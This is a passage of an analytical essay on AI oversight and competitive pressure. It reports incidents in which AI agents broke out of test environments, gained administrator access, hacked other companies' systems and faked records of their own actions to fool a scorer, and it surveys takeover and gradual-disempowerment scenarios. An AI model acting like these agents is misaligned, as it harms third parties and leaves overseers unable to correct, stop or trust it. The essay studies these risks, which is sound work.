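| Date | Event | Days before OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at about this time | 55 |
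| 27 June | After a security alert, staff find agents exchanging messages through the shared service, but let the test continue | 23 |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have gained administrator access to the service, and take it offline | 15 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, a day after the tests resume | 12 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 9 |
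| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off | 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 4 |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to the agents | 1 |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack in about two days, but OpenAI took much longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose model was behind it.

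The missed chances before the break-in are more troubling than the nine days after it. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were communicating through the shared service and probing the network, but judged that they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff repaired the service, but the leaders handling the problem didn't realise how important the messages were, even though other employees had seen similar activity in May. As with the outdated record of the school in Minab, people in the organisation had noticed the problem, but the information didn't reach those who needed it.

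### The monitoring that wasn't running

OpenAI uses AI to read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and to flag signs of misbehaviour. Before the incident, these monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these tests. According to an OpenAI employee cited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the company ran evaluations on a separate system that was not monitored by default.

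When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, on 21 July, it said it had turned off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. That goal is a good reason to turn off the safeguards that block hacking, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. But it doesn't justify going without monitoring, which can alert staff without interfering with the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But while investigating the incident, OpenAI made its monitors better at spotting this behaviour, so the estimate may partly reflect hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

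OpenAI's new rules make alerts harder to ignore. They require monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The company aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so agents could have about an hour before anyone stops them. A one-hour response would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems, but too slow at Knight Capital, which lost its money in 45 minutes.

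OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The reasons included the break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. These were small tests of a technique for deceiving the scoring program, and the investigators saw no agent trying to fool people. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. But the transcripts the investigators received contained faked results, which could have misled a monitor that looked only at those results. The agents' written reasoning usually revealed the faking, so it is important that models keep writing their reasoning openly.

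### Was it a loss of control?

Observers told Booth the incident was the first real-world case of AI escaping human control. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He thought the agent had cheated rather than gone rogue. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

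The article appeared the day after OpenAI's first announcement, before outsiders had studied the agents' reasoning. That reasoning partly supports Woodward, because most of their actions were aimed at passing the test. But many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, though nobody had asked them to. A few refused to take part.

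OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes a similar change of view inside the company. OpenAI first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on whether its staff could know what the agents were doing, correct them and stop them, not on the agents' motives. The machine in Wiener's bottle factory also did what its owner asked. From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were back on the internet, and its earlier correction had lasted only about two days.

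OpenAI could still stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. Staff began shutting down the tests within six hours of the alert on 19 July, but didn't find and shut down the last version of that family of research models until 29 July. By that standard, OpenAI lost control for about 11 days. The loss was temporary and did limited damage, so it was far from the catastrophe that stricter definitions describe.

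Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that some observers noted people had disabled some of the guardrails. This is a reason to hold OpenAI responsible, as Tucker and colleagues want, but a company can lose control of a system through its own decisions.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

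A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company left the test machines connected to the internet, so these models didn't have to break out of anything. Claude had been told the machines were offline, so it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

That explanation fits some of the runs better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. This might mean newer models behave better, but Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

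Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to notice. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July, at least 85 days later. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had detected the intrusion. Occasional spot checks probably wouldn't have helped. Someone who read a random 1.2 per cent of the runs, the share the insurance reviewer could check, would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of opening any of the six.

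Anthropic might never have looked if OpenAI had kept quiet, and OpenAI was apparently free to do so. According to Booth, laws in California and New York require companies to report such incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

### What the case means for the racing argument

The incident shows how much scope AI can have before any customer uses it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and some worked for days without supervision. It gave them few permissions, but they obtained more. Their tasks were exercises, so the stakes looked low until the agents reached another company's systems. Internal deployment is therefore an important part of premise 3, that competition widens the scope of AI, though a developer without rivals would also need to test its models.

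The evidence on premise 4, that the need for oversight outgrows its supply, is mixed. People couldn't have read everything the agents did. Even Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. But Hugging Face caught the attack with the help of AI, and the agents' hacking ability shouldn't have been a complete surprise. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect it. OpenAI also already had monitors that it could have used, so at least part of the shortage of oversight was its own choice.

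The case gives little support to premise 5, that lost oversight is hard to regain. OpenAI could lock away the research model because only a few of its staff used it and no customer relied on it.

The investigators don't say whether competition contributed. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. These covered the models, the test and the agents' behaviour, but not the company's safeguards or training. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. The company is separately reviewing how it handled the warning signs.

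The most relevant evidence comes from a September 2026 *New York Times* report. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces its opening. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

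If this account is right, OpenAI put its release schedule ahead of better monitoring, which supports premise 2, that companies can gain speed by giving up safety. But the reason for the tight schedule isn't in the passage. Marcus's subtitle, "They raced ahead, anyway", suggests a race, but a company can also hurry to satisfy investors or keep a promise to customers. The Osprey programme, for example, skipped tests to meet a funding deadline. Messages that tied the release date to a rival's plans would be much stronger evidence that competition played a part.

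## How dependence makes it costly to take control back

OpenAI could lock away its research model because no customer relied on it. A company that has rebuilt its work around an AI system also has an off switch, but may be unable to afford to use it. This is premise 5 of the racing argument, that lost oversight is hard to regain. Good evidence shows that taking work back from a machine can be slow and expensive, but the claim that a whole society could find it impossible is mostly conjecture. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, and notes that dependence on AI need not lead to this.

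### How an off switch becomes unaffordable

Suppose an insurer pays 100 people $60,000 a year each to decide claims. It buys an AI system that does the same work for $1 million a year.

1. At first the system decides claims and the staff check them. If it fails, they can take the work back the same day.
2. It rarely fails, so the company stops replacing people who leave and later lays off the rest.
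3. Managers redesign the work around the system's speed. They promise customers a decision within a minute and close the offices that handled paper files.
4. Rival insurers do the same, and competition forces them all to pass on some of the savings in lower premiums.
5. The company discovers a serious fault and considers switching the system off for a year while the supplier repairs it.

The table shows what that year would cost if the company found the fault at different times.

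| Cost in $ million | Staff still employed | Staff gone | Staff gone and rivals automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra wages, minus the AI fee saved | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Hiring and training | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Profit lost as customers leave | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | −1 | 10 | 15 |

If the fault has a 10 per cent chance of causing $80 million in legal claims that year, leaving the system on costs the company $8 million on average. The company would switch it off if it still had its staff, but not if they were gone. After its rivals had automated too, switching it off would be worth the cost only if the possible loss exceeded $150 million. The company counts only its own losses, and customers whose valid claims the system rejects could lose much more.

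Keeping all 100 people in reserve would mean paying $7 million a year for work that used to cost $6 million. Keeping 20 would cost $1.2 million a year and preserve most of the savings, and those 20 could train new staff in an emergency. But a rival that kept nobody would still have lower costs.

A whole industry may find it harder to go back to human staff than one company would. An insurer can hire experienced people from its competitors, but if every insurer has stopped training beginners, there may be nobody to hire. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that companies that replace staff with AI build up "capability debt", because they save money now by using up the human expertise they will need later. Its evidence is strongest for software, where people still have to check and maintain AI-written code, and its warnings about whole societies are forecasts.

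Some companies may be at an early stage of this process. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies, which found that employees were moving into supervisory roles. These employees might still be able to take the work back, so the finding is not evidence that the companies have lost control.

### The Collingridge dilemma

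David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what needs changing. By the time they have seen its effects, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The insurer could have switched its system off at no cost during the trial, but didn't know about the fault until its staff had gone. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that stay easy to correct when people turn out to be wrong about them, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve the problem.

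The dilemma describes a tendency, and societies have sometimes given up technologies they depended on. Most cars once ran on leaded petrol, yet countries phased it out. This took decades, but refineries could make unleaded fuel that did the same job. A technology is easier to give up when it has a good substitute.

The US military's attempt to stop using Claude is a rare documented case of a large organisation trying to remove an AI system from important work. Claude was the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks. In February 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic from federal contracts after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. More than six months later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still preparing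 to move the last of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. In late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and cited reports from March that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

The Pentagon was replacing Claude with other companies' models, not giving the work back to people. Changing suppliers works well for fixing a fault in one company's model, but it wouldn't help if all the leading models had the same fault. So even this slow process was an easier reversal than the one the insurer faced.

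### When people can't tell what has gone wrong

The insurer knew that its system had a fault, but alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a society that can't agree on whether anything is wrong. In this scenario, AI systems that learn by trial and error become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crimes by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. When officials notice the second method, they choose a better measure. This works until the systems become too complex for people to find the next loophole. People then give that job to AI as well, with another measurable goal.

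Christiano expects no single moment when everyone sees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, people really do get richer for a while, so there are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether anything is wrong. Some countries may slow down, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

The post also describes a more sudden loss of control. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as doing so gains them more of it. They would stop behaving well once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, perhaps during a war or a major cyberattack. Before then, people might have handled every small failure well without ever having a bigger one to warn them. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that after people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they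 would have no other options and the AI could stop them from reversing course.

Some evidence supports the first story. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a test score, a small example of AI pursuing a measurable goal in a way its developer didn't want. The second story is much more speculative, and Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence.

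### Competition with nobody in charge

In Christiano's stories, the AI systems have the wrong goals. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) puts more of the blame on competition between companies. In the main story, software that automates management spreads because companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from the rest of the economy. Their goods are so cheap that regulators can't show any harm to consumers.

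In one version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and stricter ones must do the same or fall behind. When people ask for a shutdown, governments can't carry it out without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Eventually the companies use up farmland, water and other resources that people need to survive.

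Critch describes one version in which companies automate their managers first and another in which they automate their engineers first, and both end the same way. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Switching off one company's AI would likewise achieve little, so Critch suggests reducing the competitive pressure on all the companies.

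The story doesn't fully explain why a company whose AI serves its shareholders would stop serving them. The board may give up control voluntarily. If regular meetings with the directors slow down an automated chief executive, and rivals have stopped holding such meetings, the board may tell the AI to stop asking for approval. The AI obeys, and the directors gradually lose track of what their company is doing.

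Paying the shareholders, however, needn't slow a company down much. Suppose one automated company reinvests all its profits and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another pays 1 per cent of its profits to people and grows by 9.9 per cent. After 50 years the second company is only about 4 per cent smaller. As long as somebody can still enforce the payments, competition threatens people's say in decisions more than it threatens their income.

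### What competition selects for

Competition also affects which AI systems people build and copy. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Individuals must vary, new ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI meets all three, because companies adapt models to different jobs, build new models from old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

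Suppose 90 per cent of business agents follow the rule "don't break the law", and the other 10 per cent follow "don't get caught breaking the law". If the second type has more ways to make money and spreads 1.2 times as fast in each generation, it will make up about half of all agents after 12 generations, even if nobody intended that. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour agents that deceive people, gain power and become part of essential services such as power grids, which would make them hard to deactivate.

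Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help an AI spread at people's expense, whether or not the AI has any intentions. The term is so broad that Hendrycks and colleagues apply it even to an AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less understandable AI. Selection for selfishness in this sense is more likely than selection for AI that would resist being switched off.

The three conditions also don't determine which traits will spread. If fines made the lawbreaking agents spread only 0.9 times as fast as the others, their share would fall from 10 to about 3 per cent over the same 12 generations. Customers influence selection too, and most want AI that does what they ask. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps a product spread, but points out that merely appearing useful does too. Customers' choices therefore protect well against faults they can see but poorly against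 hidden ones.

One of Hendrycks's own examples suggests that competition can also end dependence. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a large advantage because some websites required it and users couldn't remove it from their computers. Users still left when better browsers became available, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022. As with petrol, though, users had a substitute.

### When institutions need people less

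*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI seeks power and AI improves gradually. In the paper's view, governments and companies have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. Workers can strike, and a government that ruins its taxpayers loses revenue. If AI did almost all the work and taxes on its profits supplied most government revenue, leaders would lose much less by ignoring people.

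*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares such governments to states that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil instead of its citizens' work has less incentive to look after them. This doesn't always happen, though. Norway remains a democracy with generous public services, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, so its success is only limited evidence about a country that doesn't need its citizens' work.

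Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state influence one another, so people who lose influence in one find it harder to keep it in the others. This makes it harder for people to use the state to protect their place in the economy. Suppose voters want a law that requires a person to decide every loan application. Banks that have automated their lending can spend some of the savings on lobbying against it. The government earns more from taxing the banks' profits than it would from taxing loan officers' wages, so it has a reason to side with the banks. AI also writes much of what voters read, and the banks can pay for articles that make human lending look slow and unfair. If the law fails, the banks automate further and have more to spend on the next campaign.

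People could start to lose control before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete first with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient, their work could come to dominate the economy and culture even if the AI pulls it away from human values. Each part of this account is familiar, since companies and lobbyists already influence politics without AI, but it is unknown whether the parts would combine into an irreversible loss of control.

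### Would people let it happen?

The most detailed critique is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Davidson calls rough notes. Davidson argues that people would lose their wages but still own property, including the AI systems and what they produce. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Davidson thinks this would put enormous power in the hands of a few owners and officials, but sees little reason for them to lose control as well. Davidson guesses that, if AI is well aligned, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Most people would lose their influence whether everyone was disempowered or power became extremely concentrated, so the objection offers them less reassurance than it offers those few owners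 and officials.

Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but she couldn't if nobody needed her labour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that people can keep a legal title after losing the power that went with it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, though he has almost no say over how much they collect or how the government spends the money.

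But kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I of England fought a civil war to keep his, and his opponents executed him. This suggests that the people in charge would resist a transfer of power to AI if they saw it coming.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection to gradual scenarios in general. These scenarios include many feedback loops that speed up the decline but none that slow it, so society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice, people who feel threatened by a technology organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but conflict over AI could itself cause major disruption.

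Voters, unlike individual companies, can change the rules for everyone. If a law made every insurer switch off the faulty system, none would lose customers to a rival that kept using it. In the example, switching off the system would then cost each insurer about $7 million instead of $15 million, though hiring would become more expensive with all of them looking for staff. But a national law can't bind foreign competitors, so Christiano expects countries that slow down alone to fall behind.

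AI itself might help people keep their influence. Davidson suggests that everyone could have a truthful AI that represented their political interests and warned them if they were about to lose power. Handing decisions to well-aligned AI could even increase people's effective control, because the AI might be much better than they are at getting what they want.

Whom the AI serves matters a great deal. An AI loyal to a ministry may give its officials excellent advice on protecting the ministry's budget without serving citizens. People may also not want the truth. Davidson's attempt at the strongest case for gradual disempowerment included people who preferred AI that played down the risks and who took warnings from others as attacks on their status. Davidson found that version more convincing than expected.

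The history of automation is the best evidence against all these accounts. Machines took over most farm work and a lot of factory work without ending human control, and people in industrial countries became much richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economies and states still needed people after those changes. The history is therefore reassuring if AI replaces only some kinds of work, but a poor guide to what happens if it replaces nearly all of them. No economy is close to that point, and many organisations have been slow to adopt the AI that already exists.

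Davidson also thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and more capable AI will help them respond. Collingridge's dilemma is the main reason to doubt this. The insurer learned a lot about its system over the years, but by then it had no staff to take over. A company can cheaply check whether it is in the same position by switching its AI off for a day every few months and seeing how much of the work its people can still do.

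## The case that wide deployment makes AI easier to control

Some developers and researchers expect AI to avoid the problem Collingridge feared, in which people understand a technology only once they depend on it too much to change it. Companies can release AI in stages, customers reject products they can't trust, and most organisations take years to reorganise around anything new. AI can also do much of the checking that overwhelms human reviewers. If they are right, wider use gives people more control, and premises 3 to 5 of the racing argument are weaker than they look.

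### Learning from use

OpenAI releases models of gradually increasing ability and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, a policy it calls iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak models as if they were dangerous, so the company initially held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

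There is a strong statistical case that releasing an agent to some customers first helps its developer find rare faults. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If 1,000 customers then give the agent 1,000 tasks each, the fault will appear about ten times. The developer can repair it before offering the agent to a million customers, for whom it would have appeared about 10,000 times at the same rate of use.

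Use can also expose faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, and over the next two years it found that misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a more recent example. The company let some staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods, and saw failures that its existing tests had missed. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then published the results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better and added a monitor that reviews its work as a whole, because a series of steps can be dangerous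 even if each one looks harmless. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

This is how iterative deployment should work, although OpenAI assessed its own repairs and gave no detection rates. But OpenAI didn't apply the lesson across the whole company in time. It published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened in tests that nobody was monitoring. Even the small failure on GitHub was partly irreversible, because other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work, although OpenAI quickly withdrew the post. That did no harm, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to recall.

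Learning from use works less well if a company keeps its strongest models to itself. If only 500 employees use the agent in the example, for 100 tasks each, the chance that the fault appears at all is about 39 per cent. The company can still learn from any faults that appear, as OpenAI did, but outsiders learn only what it tells them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that this duty depends entirely on what counts as serious. A narrow definition could leave out harmless escapes, which might let regulators learn about a fault before it does damage.

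Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's argument shifts the burden of proof in favour of releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Competition strengthens this objection, because a company in a hurry can defend almost any release as a chance to learn. OpenAI does expect that some future models may be too risky for general release, and that it may offer them only to trusted users or in restricted settings.

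### Self-interest, liability and reputation

An AI system that nobody can control is usually a bad product. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that market forces will therefore be the main reason people stay in control, with help from regulation.

The main example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety record of the four companies compared. Cruise expanded more aggressively and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Tesla faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) describes Waymo as the market leader in the United States.

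Four companies are a small sample, and regulators as well as customers punished carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation "small but helpful", but they also write that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, which makes the example better evidence for regulation than for self-interest alone. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* also warns that self-driving companies will cut corners without sufficient regulation and clear industry standards.

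Car crashes are also unusually easy to blame on the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with the harms of social media, which researchers still struggle to trace to particular products. Social media companies arguably neglected safety, and competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms. When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the company responsible is easy to identify, as it is after a car crash. The gradual loss of a profession's skills is harder to trace to a particular product, so reputation is a much weaker protection against it.

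The law can make companies pay for harm that customers wouldn't punish. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case and argues that companies can't excuse themselves by saying that an agent behaved unpredictably, because after so many published incidents they should foresee that agents may exceed their instructions. On 16 November 2026 the State of California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If California wins, careless testing will become expensive for companies even when it hasn't caused a catastrophe.

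Liability works only if a court can identify who is responsible. Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical systems can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it, and that responsibility is harder to establish when agents from several organisations work together. They propose a register of agents to fix this, so they have an interest in emphasising the problem. It is also unsettled whether companies should be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents unless the companies could manage and insure the risk. That might be good for the most dangerous uses.

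Even perfect courts couldn't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Its shareholders would therefore lose money on a $5 billion precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would be well worthwhile for society. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company could be so powerful that its failure would take civilisation down with it.

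They worry less about competition between countries, because they expect a country with lax rules to suffer most of the resulting accidents itself. They compare AI to nuclear power, which did not set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did. The comparison fits robotaxis, whose accidents happen in the cities that license them, much better than it fits internet-connected agents. OpenAI's agents did their damage on another company's servers and could have reached servers abroad just as easily.

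### Slow adoption

In the best-known part of their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little to raise factories' productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories around it. If AI spreads as slowly, institutions will have decades to adapt.

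They also expect organisations to trust AI with important work only after it has proved reliable, which would undermine premise 3, that competition widens the scope of AI. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave a similar system an important job. Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues which proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. The distinction matters to buyers because a clinic whose agent gets 95 per cent of bookings right still has 50 wrong ones in every 1,000, and may not know which they are.

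Figures from late 2026 support the claim that adoption is slow on average, but they also show how uneven it is. The business figures come from Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the employee figures come from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). The figure for Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, comes from *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

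| Group | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| US employees | 16% use it daily, and 53% at least a few times a year |
| US businesses | 25% use it |
| US computing and publishing firms | More than 60% use it |
| Google DeepMind | AI makes 91.3% of code changes |

Even these figures may exaggerate how much people rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that most doctors in one American survey used AI, but only about 12 per cent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Heavy use also doesn't always replace experts. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but it has hired 55 per cent more radiologists since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would overtake them, according to Prospect.

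Slow adoption isn't always careful, though. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. The failure gave hospitals a reason to be more careful, but only after they had used a faulty tool on patients.

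The averages matter least where a severe loss of control seems most likely to begin. The most capable agents work inside the companies that build them, and those companies use AI far more than the average business does. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although the war in Iran shows that armed forces can use it on a large scale. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they concede that attackers can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. An escaped agent could do the same, since it can use whatever access it finds.

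### How much do people still steer AI development?

Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people still direct most AI development, even though AI writes most of the code. According to Huxiu, only 11.9 per cent of merge requests (proposed changes to the company's code) needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1 per cent, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts themselves. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its progress.

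A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to mean that AI helps scientists build its successors, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for AI that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and says this hasn't happened yet.

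The 88 per cent figure is weaker evidence of control than it seems, because it measures how often people give instructions. An engineer who tells an agent three times to fix a failing test has steered it, but she may not have read the code. The amount of code also matters, because Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If an engineer's output grew that much and AI produced 11.9 per cent of it with little steering, that part would be about 95 per cent as large as her entire earlier output. She would have to steer the rest, which would be about seven times as much code as she once wrote.

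Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would escape external limits such as slow experiments and regulation. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### AI that checks AI

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the racing argument that people can't approve every action. They instead recommend methods that take less human attention, such as narrow permissions, automatic shutdowns, reversible actions, and AI that refers only the risky decisions to a person. In their 2025 guide they wrote that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That looks too optimistic after the break-ins of 2026, though several of them happened because companies hadn't used the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

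Medicine offers good evidence that AI can strengthen human checking. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The share of cancers missed was about a quarter lower with AI. Interim results had shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent.

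Because the trial assigned women at random, it is stronger evidence than the Polish colonoscopy study. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Cancers that appeared between screenings are a stricter test of what the radiologists had missed. These were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial also didn't test how well the radiologists would do if they lost the AI after years of using it. And an AI agent, unlike a tumour, may try to hide what it is doing from its overseer.

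Researchers call the harder problem scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as finding ways for a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger one, for example by having two strong systems debate in front of a weaker judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how well such supervision works in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025).

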